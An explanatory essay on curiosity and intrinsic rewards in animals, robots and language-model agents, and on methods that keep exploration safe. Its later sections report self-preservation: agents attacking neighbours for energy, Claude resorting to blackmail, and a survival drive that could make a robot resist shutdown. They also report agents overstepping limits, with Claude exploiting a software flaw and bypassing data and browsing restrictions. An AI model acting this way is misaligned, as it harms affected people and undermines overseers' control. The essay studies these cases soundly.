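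Dying ends all variety, so the formula produces a kind of thirst without any reward for water. Take a rat that chooses evenly among four directions, which is worth 2 bits per step, and ignore the second term. With a discount of 0.9, an endless life of wandering is worth $2/(1-0.9) = 20$ bits. Now suppose the rat will die of thirst in five steps unless it walks straight to a well five steps away. Walking straight there has no variety, but leaves the rat free to wander afterwards:

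$$0.9^5 \times 20 \approx 11.8$$

Wandering until it dies is worth only the other 8.2 bits, so the rat goes to the well. An infinite penalty for death would also keep the rat alive, but Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue that it would then stay as far from danger as possible, whereas a rat that maximises variety uses all the safe ground.

The theory is elegant, but its flexibility makes it hard to test. A negative $\beta$ favours actions with reliable results, roughly as empowerment does, while a large positive $\beta$ favours actions with surprising results. Moreno-Bote and colleagues list how to tell such theories apart as an open question. They also point out that a gambler who followed their principle might never leave a roulette wheel with endless possible bets. Parental care is a more common problem for the theory. A bird that lures a predator away from its nest risks its own future options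 to protect its chicks. This makes sense if evolution favours offspring, but not if the bird's only objective is to keep its own options open.

### Bodily needs as rewards

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start with the body instead. Each internal quantity $h_i$, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a set point $h_i^*$. The animal's total drive is a kind of distance from all the set points, and its reward is the amount by which that distance shrinks:

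$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n} \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, an animal whose energy is 3 units below its set point has a drive of $\sqrt{3^4} = 9$. A meal that restores one unit lowers the drive to $\sqrt{2^4} = 4$, so the reward is 5. The next unit gives a reward of only 3, because the animal is less hungry. If the animal is also 3 units short of water, the first meal lowers its drive from 12.7 to 9.8 and gives a reward of 2.9, so food is less rewarding when the animal is also thirsty.

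Keramati and Gutkin proved that, if an animal discounts later rewards, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps its body closest to its set points. Without discounting, an animal that nearly froze and then warmed up again would earn the same total reward as one that had stayed warm, because the loss from cooling and the gain from warming would cancel out.

Their simulations also suggest how a beginner might avoid deadly extremes without experiencing them. They started 100,000 agents 30 units from the set point and let them move one unit at a time for 1,500 trials. None got further than 61 units away. An agent that wandered outwards usually wandered back soon, and by then it had learned that going outwards was unpleasant. This protects against dangers that build up gradually, such as hunger or cold, but not against sudden ones, such as a fall down the stairs.

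The rats that preferred a maze to free food evidently wanted more than homeostasis. An animal that wanted only to stay near its set points would have no reason to explore once it was comfortable, and could settle in a dark room with food and water and never leave.

### Drives that serve an unseen end

An animal can't wait for digestion before learning whether a food was worth eating. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it uses taste to estimate a food's benefit, which would explain why animals like saccharin, a sweetener with no calories. In one experiment they discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that sent the same amount directly to the stomach. The animals learned to seek the sensation of drinking, which is normally a good sign that water is on its way.

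In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto showed how evolution could produce such a gap. They separated fitness, which measures how well a creature does over its life, from reward, which is the only signal the creature learns from. They then tested many reward functions on simulated creatures and kept those that led to the greatest fitness.

In one simulation, fitness depended only on how much food a creature ate, and the food came in boxes that it had to learn to open. In a version where the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life, the best reward function also encouraged the creature to open them, so it practised and was ready when food appeared. In another simulation, fitness counted only the time a creature spent not hungry. The best reward function punished thirst too, because the creature couldn't eat while it was thirsty.

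The creature does not know that food is coming. Opening boxes is a terminal goal for the creature but only a means of increasing fitness, and the same is probably true of much animal curiosity. This could also happen with the cup robot if its engineers gave it a drive to open cupboards because that helps it find cups. The robot would still open cupboards in a house where they held no cups. Evolution corrects a misplaced drive only over generations, as creatures that have it leave fewer offspring, whereas engineers would have to notice the problem themselves.

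### From bodily need to concern for others

Some researchers hope that machines with bodily needs would come to care about people. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed that an intelligent agent should have its own goal of self-preservation. A robot made of soft, sensor-filled materials could detect a cut in its skin and look for ways to protect itself. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expected such a robot to discover basic goals and values "organically", and suggested two rules for it, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy".

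Christov-Moore and colleagues, who include Damasio, have since tried to derive the second rule from the first. They argue that an agent that can die has to keep its options open over a long future. Other agents can increase or reduce those options, so it benefits from keeping useful partners alive and able to act. They also argue that because a vulnerable agent never fully controls even its own body, it has no sharp boundary between itself and the rest of the world, and may come to treat a reliable partner as part of itself.

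One objection is that an agent with needs has a reason to protect itself, but to help others only while they are useful to it. A farmer looks after a plough horse because the farm depends on it, and may sell it for meat after buying a tractor. An agent would have a firmer basis for caring about a partner if it treated the partner as part of itself, but it could depend on the partner without ever doing so.

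Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether having needs is enough to make an agent share food. Two simulated agents each had high or low energy, and only one of them, the possessor, had food. At every step it could eat or pass food to its partner. The possessor's drive was 0.05 when its energy was high and 3.00 when it was low. If it passed the food while its energy was high, it had a 10% chance of becoming hungry, which raised its drive by an average of 0.29, and it gained nothing. It rarely shared, even when it could see that its partner was hungry.

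Yoshida and Man then added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's own. Feeding a hungry partner brought a reward of about 1.47, well above what the possessor lost by sharing, and it learned to share. When it could also see its partner's state, it passed food more often when the partner needed it. Knowing about another's need wasn't enough without a reward for relieving it, which fits Byrnes's view that human kindness rests on innate social drives.

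In a more elaborate test, both agents could move, and an agent that had an accident got help only if its partner brought food. Agents with only their own needs still didn't learn to help. This test bears more directly on Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument, because each agent might someday need the other. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and with a discount of 0.99 the agents effectively looked about 100 steps ahead, so the chance of needing rescue in that time was around 5%. Agents that planned further ahead might have learned to look after each other, though still for their own benefit.

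Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent showed concern for another only when its drive included the other's, and they cite this result as support for extending the self to include others. But an engineer who adds a partner's needs to a robot's reward builds in the concern directly, so it does not arise from the robot's own vulnerability.

Shared needs might still help a robot understand people. In Yoshida and Man's last experiments, an agent learned how its own energy level affected its outward expression, then used the same rule to infer its partner's energy level. This worked because both agents expressed their energy levels in exactly the same way. A household robot's body is very different from a child's, so learning how it expresses its own low battery won't tell it why the child is crying.

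A robot with a will to survive might resist shutdown or correction. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but think that a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous. Engineers could instead leave self-preservation as an instrumental goal, so that the cup robot protects itself only to keep collecting cups.

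## Language-model agents that choose what to explore

Language-model agents get their habits from human text and from whatever training their developers add, whereas animals got their drives from evolution. These agents act by typing commands or calling software tools, so they are embodied only in the broad sense, but they are the most capable artificial systems that act. *ECHO*, by Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, describes agents that work in a terminal, a text window for entering commands, as "the closest thing language models have to an embodied setting". The agent types a command, the computer carries it out, and the reply shows the agent what its action did.

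### Experience the model found for itself

IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) describes an experiment at the company Induction Labs. A model explored a terminal, choosing for itself what to try, and the company used the results to train a world model of the terminal. On a terminal benchmark that the company had held out of the training, the trained model beat GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the family that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced in July. Li's method, which he calls intrinsic discovery, also produced up to five times more diverse states of the terminal.

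This is the most direct evidence so far that a capable model can find useful training data without people choosing it. But the claim that the company used no human-supervised data applies only to that stage of training. A model that types sensible commands almost certainly learned from human text first. Sol is also a general-purpose model, so it is less surprising that a model trained on terminals beats it at terminal tasks than it would be if that model beat it at everything else.

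The figure for diversity is harder to interpret. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) argues that the main purpose of intrinsic motivation is to build world models that let an agent adapt to new tasks with little or no practice. On that view, the number of states an agent reaches is a useful proxy, but it doesn't specify what the agent should learn. An agent could reach ten thousand states by creating ten thousand files with random names, and learn very little about computers. The benchmark result therefore matters more than the fivefold increase in diversity.

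An agent can also learn more from experience it already has. Standard training uses only whether the agent completed the task, not the terminal's output, so a failed attempt teaches it little even if the error messages showed exactly what went wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues train on that output as well. This improves the agent's world model but gives it no particular incentive to seek surprises.

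### Curiosity bonuses for problems people set

Most research on curiosity in language models aims more narrowly to help them solve problems that people choose. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists intrinsic rewards as one of five ways to make a model explore, alongside methods such as searching a tree of partial solutions. The model needs help exploring because it usually gets a reward only for its final answer. If it solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, and the algorithm scores eight attempts against their average, all eight will fail 92% of the time. They then have the same score, so the model learns nothing from them.

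The exploration bonuses that worked in video games don't transfer easily to language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) points out that counting visits doesn't suit such a large range of possible answers, and that random network distillation needs extra networks that complicate training at scale. It proposes a bonus based on the model's own internal representations. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried counting. They converted each line of reasoning into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells and counted how often the model landed in each cell. Most answers ended up in the same few cells or their neighbours, so the counts barely distinguished new ideas from old ones.

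They turned to the model's surprise at its own answer:

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q) \qquad \tilde{r} = r + \omega \min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

Here $q$ is the problem, $o_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or part of a word) of an answer with $T$ tokens, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gave that token. $B$ is high if the model wrote something it considered unlikely. The ordinary reward is $r$, and $\omega$ and $\alpha$ set the size of the bonus. The bonus can never exceed $\omega|r|/\kappa$. With invented values of $\omega = \alpha = 1$ and $\kappa = 4$, four answers would score as follows:

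| Answer | Ordinary reward | Surprise $B$ | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and familiar | 1 | 0.1 | 1.10 |
| Right and unfamiliar | 1 | 0.6 | 1.25 |
| Wrong and familiar | −1 | 0.1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong and unfamiliar | −1 | 0.6 | −0.75 |

The model receives the highest reward for an unusual solution that works and the lowest for a mistake it was confident about. Without the cap, a page of gibberish with a surprise of 6 would receive a reward of 5 despite being wrong. This is a version of the noisy-TV problem in which the model can generate the noise itself.

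Dai and colleagues also tested a bonus for disagreement among several estimates of how well an answer was going. Their methods raised scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, by about 3 percentage points, or roughly half a question on a 15-question paper. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead rewards uncertainty with an entropy term that encourages longer and deeper chains of reasoning. Dai and colleagues object that an ordinary entropy bonus depends only on how widely the model spreads probability across its options. The bonus is therefore the same whichever option the model takes, so it can't single out a confident mistake.

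These gains are useful, but we can infer little from them about the goals a curious machine would pursue. Dai and colleagues typically reduce the bonus as training goes on, and the cap keeps it secondary to the task throughout. The model learns to try unfamiliar solutions to problems that people still choose.

*Open-ended scientific discovery via Bayesian Surprise* has the system choose hypotheses by how far the evidence shifts its beliefs, whereas most AI systems for scientific discovery start from a question that people have asked. The shift is measured by the same KL divergence as information gain. If an experiment raises the system's confidence in a hypothesis from 50% to 90%, the surprise is 0.53 bits. If its confidence was already 85%, the surprise is only 0.02 bits. A language model's initial beliefs come largely from human text, so it would tend to investigate areas where that text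 is wrong or incomplete. That might be a very good way to do science, but it differs from exploration by a robot that starts with no knowledge.

A model can also be good at exploring without being inclined to explore. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 469*, describes DiG-bench, a set of 70 games that measure how well models work out the hidden laws of a miniature world. A model could master all 70 games when asked to and still never start one unprompted.

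### What agents do without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents no task and told them they could do what they wanted. They ran on six models from four companies, with three runs for each model. An agent could keep notes and send messages to a human operator, who gave minimal replies and didn't start conversations. Whenever the agent finished, a program started it again with its last note to itself, for ten cycles in all. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

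| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

One o3 agent studied how ants find routes, designed an algorithm in which simulated ants also leave repellent marks, and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, so it reasoned through the code and identified four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its notes first instead, and treated the failed prediction as a discovery about itself.

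The agents didn't sit idle, but the prompt described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and required them to choose what to explore, which comes close to assigning exploration as the task. Some models behaved consistently across runs, but Szeider set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, between 0 and 0.2, so repeated runs of one model would tend to be alike anyway. Eleven of the 18 agents studied themselves, which is not very surprising because they had nothing else to examine except their notes and an operator.

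The agents on Cloos and colleagues' simulated island had more to do, and copies of a single model behaved differently from identical starts. Eight of the thirteen agents climbed to the island's highest point. Another never stepped onto a raised platform and spent most of its thirty hours laying out patterns, including a butterfly and a sailboat. Some agents also paused for a while. One built a spiral galaxy, wrote that it was resting on the edge of it, and answered each automatic prompt to continue with a single full stop. Without those prompts, its run might have ended much sooner.

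None of Szeider's agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. The lack of requests is mildly reassuring, because an agent could easily have sent one to the operator. The lack of escape attempts is less reassuring, since the agents had no tools for escaping.

### Agents that can starve

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, where moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1 and finding food added 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no goal.

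When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini settled near it, whereas agents running on GPT-4o kept roaming. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o has a persistent drive to explore that doesn't depend on need. The roaming is the closest thing to curiosity in their study, but they mapped where the agents went, not what they learned. At every step, each agent had to choose from a list of actions that included four ways to move and one way to stay, so a simple habit of moving could produce the same map.

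The harshest test put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. One Gemini model stopped attacking, but the other attacked as often as before.

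The published averages and spreads are consistent with six trials per condition, in which case GPT-4o would have attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The result is suggestive, but I wouldn't rely much on the exact percentages.

In another test, the agents were told to fetch treasure from the north. With a safe route, seven of the eight models always complied. When the route led through poison that the prompt described as deadly, compliance fell to 33% for four of the models, including GPT-4o, and stayed at 100% for three. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. The refusals could also be a sensible reading of the task, because an agent that expects to die on the way has little chance of collecting the treasure.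 Even the models that always complied got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having the agent die only after completing the task.

### Whether the agents are imitating human text

Both Szeider and the team of Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour they saw to human writing, which is full of people who struggle to stay alive, fill free time with projects or wonder who they are. A model that has learned to continue such text may reproduce these patterns when it acts as an agent. A prompt about a starving creature next to a weaker one resembles the start of many stories, and it makes sense that calling the situation a game would change how some models continue it.

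Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude, which had resorted to blackmail. The company believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic also says it has fully removed the problem from newer models. If so, the behaviour came from particular training, and a capable model need not develop it.

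Imitation can't be the whole explanation, though. GPT-4o attacked and GPT-4.1 didn't, although both came from OpenAI and presumably learned from much of the same text. All three Opus agents philosophised, while all three GPT-5 agents carried out projects. Differences in later training seem the most likely cause. Imitation also doesn't rule out real discovery. The island agents may have learned from books how a curious person behaves, but they discovered the mid-jump throw by trying it.

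The explanation limits what we can conclude from these studies about other machines. A robot that learned only from its own experience would have read no stories about survival, so GPT-4o's attacks are poor evidence about what it would do. They are better evidence about a robot that uses a language model to plan, as AutoRT's robots did. Such a robot may acquire habits from human text through the model, whatever reward its engineers choose. A habit copied from stories can still do harm, for example if it leads an agent to take its neighbour's food.

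### Agents that went beyond what people had approved

The actions that have caused the most concern in 2026 came from agents that had been given tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites and servers in ways it should not have. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on certain data and on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and it considers them significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September.

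Those earlier incidents arose during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic wrote in its assessment that the models kept trying to solve the exercises, except in some cases when they tried to end the task. They didn't hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

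An agent that gets around a restriction to find the answer to its task is treating information as a means. Nothing in these cases suggests that Claude sought the data for its own sake, so it would be a mistake to call this curiosity. The incidents are relevant to the question about limits, because they show that a capable agent may recognise a restriction and still work around it when it blocks the result people asked for.

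A curious agent would make that problem harder because it would run into more restrictions. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agent has a 1% chance of bypassing each restriction it meets. The chance that it bypasses at least one is 2% if its task involves two restrictions, but 87% if it explores widely and meets 200.

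## Tests of methods that keep exploration safe

An intrinsic reward sends a robot towards whatever it knows least about, where its predictions of danger are also least reliable. Suppose the cup robot is outside a room it has never entered. Going in would earn a novelty bonus of 5, and its world model, trained only on harmless rooms, predicts a damage penalty of 0.1. The robot goes in because it expects a net reward of 4.9, but there is an open cellar hatch behind the door, and the true penalty is 10.

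A designer can make the robot more careful by adding a multiple of its uncertainty to the predicted cost. If the uncertainty is 4 and the multiple is 3, going in is worth

$$5 - (0.1 + 3 \times 4) = -7.1$$

and the robot stays out. This time the caution saves it from the hatch. But it would also stay out of a perfectly safe room with the same figures, and because it never goes in, it never learns which kind of room this is. The remedy also assumes that the robot knows how little it knows. With an uncertainty of only 0.5, going in would be worth 3.4, and the robot would fall through the hatch after all.

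Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues discussed safe exploration in their 2016 research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Cohen and colleagues drew on it for their own list of approaches, which includes penalising risk, learning from demonstrations, exploring in simulation and staying close to familiar states. Most current methods develop one or more of these ideas, and engineers have tried a few on physical robots.

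### A budget for harm

Constrained optimisation keeps reward and cost separate. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward $J_r$ among those whose expected cost $J_c$ is no more than a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

A common solution is to train the agent on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. The program raises the multiplier $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average cost is below.

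Suppose the cup robot can drive fast, for a reward of 10 and a damage score of 3 from knocking into furniture, or carefully, for a reward of 7 and a damage score of 0.5. The limit on the damage score is 1. The multiplier starts at 0, and after each round the program changes it by a quarter of the difference between the damage score and the limit.

| Round | $\lambda$ | Fast | Careful | Robot drives |
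|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 7 | Fast |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 6.75 | Fast |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 6.5 | Fast |
| 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 6.25 | Carefully |
| 5 | 1.375 | 5.88 | 6.31 | Carefully |
| 6 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 6.38 | Carefully |
| 7 | 1.125 | 6.63 | 6.44 | Fast |

From then on, the robot repeats a cycle of four careful drives and one fast one, so its average cost is exactly 1. It obeys the limit only on average, and it went well over it in the first three rounds. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that many such algorithms ensure safety only once learning has finished. That is a serious drawback for a robot that learns in someone's house.

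*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe-learning methods on simulated bodies that included a humanoid and a spider. The eight tasks each had three levels of difficulty, and every agent trained for 500 million steps. No method was best across the tasks, and learning safe behavior from camera images remained largely unsolved. A policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25, which is fairly lenient. If each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost, a robot can speed for 24 steps in every episode and still count as safe.

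More recent results are better. The method in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) broke the safety limit in fewer than 0.5% of episodes on two simulated tasks, while earning nearly as much reward as the best older methods. On a third task, with a simulated race car, it was safer than two other recent methods but earned less reward.

*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a walking robot designed to work on the Moon. In simulation, five thousand copies of the robot each ran for ten seconds on mildly rough ground, and none broke a hard constraint. The robot may break soft constraints some of the time. When the engineers left one of these out of training, the share of time the robot spent in violation rose from 6.45% to 52.91%.

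Zero violations in 5,000 runs is still statistically consistent with a true rate of about one in 1,700 runs. A robot working ten hours a day would complete 3,600 ten-second runs, so the test can't rule out two violations a day.

Some researchers have also tried to keep the robot safe during training. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with humanoid and flying robots, gives a high-probability bound on how far a policy can exceed its safety limit. The bound consists of any bias in the robot's estimates plus a sampling error that shrinks as the robot makes more practice runs. It holds throughout training if the first policy is safe; otherwise, the violation falls towards the bound as training goes on.

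### Shields

A shield is a program that checks each action before the robot carries it out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues. It works like this:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The shield looks up which actions its rules allow in the robot's present state.
3. If they allow the proposal, the robot carries it out unchanged.
4. If they don't, the robot takes another action, for example the allowed one with the highest estimated value.

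Suppose the robot is at the top of the stairs and values driving forward at 4, turning left at 2.5 and reversing at 1. The shield forbids driving forward, so the robot turns left. If an action is a continuous quantity, such as the force of a motor, the shield can change it to a permitted value instead.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that the agent should learn from the action it carried out, not only the one it proposed. Otherwise the robot might credit "drive forward" with the harmless results of turning left, and conclude that driving off the top stair is safe. But learning from the executed action teaches the robot nothing about the stairs, so if it expected to find something new and interesting at the bottom, it still does.

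Unlike a multiplier, a shield can work from the start of training, but somebody has to know the dangers beforehand. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) explain in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that shielding needs a model of the environment, and that building one takes a lot of engineering and some expertise in formal methods. They say this is why few people use shields, and they offer a software library that connects their shield-building tool to standard learning programs.

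A model can also leave out a possible action, such as the jump Mohamed and colleagues' humanoid used to get over the wall of its maze. Rules in plain language are easier to write but less exact. AutoRT used such rules to screen the tasks proposed for its robots, and some unsuitable tasks still got through.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that learns a model from the agent's experience, instead of requiring a finished one, and keeps revising the shield. To improve the shield, the agent has to collect some data from actions the shield currently forbids, so the design of the safeguard also involves a conflict between curiosity and safety.

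On physical robots, the main drawback so far has been slow learning. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a safety layer that researchers have used while fine-tuning an air hockey robot. The layer is effective and needs little computation, but it hampers exploration, especially early in training. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shields and similar constraints often need special hardware and coordination between several robots. It replaces them with simple geometric rules, which seems sensible for one arm at one table, though a robot that moves through a house would need many more rules.

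### Curiosity within the budget

Two methods from ETH Zurich let a robot explore while it keeps to a cost limit, and both have worked on a physical machine. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, call theirs SOOPER. It starts with a cautious policy, which engineers obtain from a simulator or from recorded data. The robot trains several world models and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. Then:

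1. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to the predicted cost of taking that action and following the cautious policy afterwards. It also adds a multiple of the uncertainty.
2. If the total is below the limit, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise the cautious policy chooses the action.
3. Between runs, the robot practises inside its world model, where it earns a curiosity bonus for the same uncertainty. An imagined run ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over.

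Suppose the limit is 10, the robot has already incurred a cost of 3, the model predicts 2 more, and the uncertainty is multiplied by 3. If the uncertainty is 1, the total is 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 and the robot goes ahead. If the uncertainty is 2, the total is 3 + 2 + 6 = 11 and the cautious policy takes over.

The robot therefore favors uncertain options when it plans and is cautious about them when it acts. It tends to explore at the edge of what it knows, and what it learns there reduces its uncertainty about what lies beyond. For example, it might first look into the unknown room from the doorway. If the camera shows the hatch, the predicted cost might rise to 9 and the uncertainty fall to 0.5. Going in is then worth $5 - 9 - 1.5 = -5.5$, so the robot still stays out, but now because it has seen the hatch. If the camera shows bare carpet, the predicted cost stays at 0.1 and the robot goes in.

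SOOPER kept within the limit throughout training in five simulated tasks whose physics differed from what the cautious policy had trained on. Wendl and colleagues also used it to train a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car kept within the limit while learning and ended up earning about twice as much reward as the cautious policy. This is probably the best evidence so far that curiosity-driven exploration can be safe on a physical robot, though it comes from only one short course.

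Vignola and colleagues argue that methods like this often make a robot more cautious than it needs to be. They replace the uncertainty penalty with a requirement that a plan stay within the limit in every sampled world model. Suppose the limit is 5 and five models predict harm scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 12 for entering a room. The average is 2.54, but the plan fails because the fifth score is over the limit. In both simulated tasks, an agent that checked only the average prediction broke the limit, while the agent that checked every model did not. Results on a real race car were similar over three repetitions. The harm score was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, so a gentle bump could still fall within the limit.

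They also treat curiosity as a requirement instead of a bonus. Each run must pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty, and the robot stops exploring once no safe policy can meet that minimum. Curiosity here is instrumental, in the sense used earlier.

Both methods need a safe policy to start from. Vignola and colleagues say that nobody can certify a policy as safe without prior knowledge. They prove that the robot ends up with a nearly optimal policy, but only among those it can reach through gradual changes that are all safe. The robot may never learn about a harmless room that lies beyond a dangerous corridor. Both methods also divide practice into separate runs. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this means resetting the robot by hand, which is hard to arrange outside a laboratory.

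### Pessimism about the unknown

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) consider it impossible for designers to list and forbid every bad outcome in a sufficiently complex environment. They describe an ideal agent that avoids disasters nobody has specified. The agent selects its world models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

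Suppose staying in the hall is worth 0.5 to the cup robot whatever happens, and it has three theories about the study:

| Theory | Probability | Value of going in |
|---|---|---|
| The study is safe | 90% | 0.8 |
| A shelf is loose | 7% | 0.2 |
| The floor is rotten | 3% | 0 |

The average value of going in is about 0.73, so an ordinary agent goes in. With $\beta$ at 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers the first two theories. The worst value is then 0.2, so it stays in the hall. With $\beta$ at 0.85, it would consider only the first theory and go in.

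Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which could be a person or a program known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one world model and one theory of the mentor's behaviour at random from its beliefs. The mentor chooses the action if it would do better in that world than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst case is zero whatever the agent does.

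Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. For example, the agent may consider a world exactly like the real one except that all rewards stop forever once a vase breaks. Until a vase breaks, the agent would observe the same things in both worlds, so it cannot rule out the imaginary one. Because breaking the vase is worth nothing in that world, the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The same argument applies to a disaster that nobody has thought of, provided a program of limited complexity could detect it.

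If $w_E$ is the weight the agent gives to the imaginary world at the start, the chance that it ever causes the event first is at most

$$\frac{1 - \beta}{w_E}$$

If the starting weight is one in a million, keeping this chance below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which could make the relevant weights much larger.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. A sufficiently pessimistic robot would probably not break the vase, but it would also probably not open the study door until its mentor had done so. Still, the agent does more than copy its mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward of the other, and the agent comes to favour the better action however pessimistic it is.

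This agent could run only with a very simple set of world models, and Cohen and Hutter report no experiments. They mention Gaskett, who found experimentally in 2003 that a related form of extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Cohen and Hutter's result is best read as proof that an agent could avoid unspecified disasters in principle.

### Asking a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter had designed a simpler agent, Mentee, in response to their theorem that thorough explorers end up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee is curious but leaves the exploring to a mentor. At each step it estimates how much it would learn about the world and about the mentor if the mentor took over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the action it expects to earn the most reward.

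Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn, so its chance of handing control to its mentor falls to zero, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. Cohen and colleagues say that the method makes only exploration safe. Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it wrongly assumed that an unfamiliar place was like a familiar one.

The test of Mentee used a grid of 10 by 10 cells, where each cell had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor was a program that knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than its mentor and more than three agents designed to explore thoroughly, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps, or about four minutes in every hour. That would be a reasonable amount of supervision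 for a new household robot, but no human mentor would know where all the traps are, as the program did.

People could instead watch the robot and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this where it works, because it interferes less. But they worry that a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and fail to recognise the danger when a robot begins it.

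In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) later proved that, in general, an algorithm must either keep consulting its mentor or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that a standard algorithm could learn.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that also have to earn reward. In its example, two actions look alike, but one leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent can't tell them apart on its own, but it can ask a mentor. The paper's agent asks whenever its situation is too unlike any it has met before. Over time, its average shortfall in reward against the mentor falls to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks.

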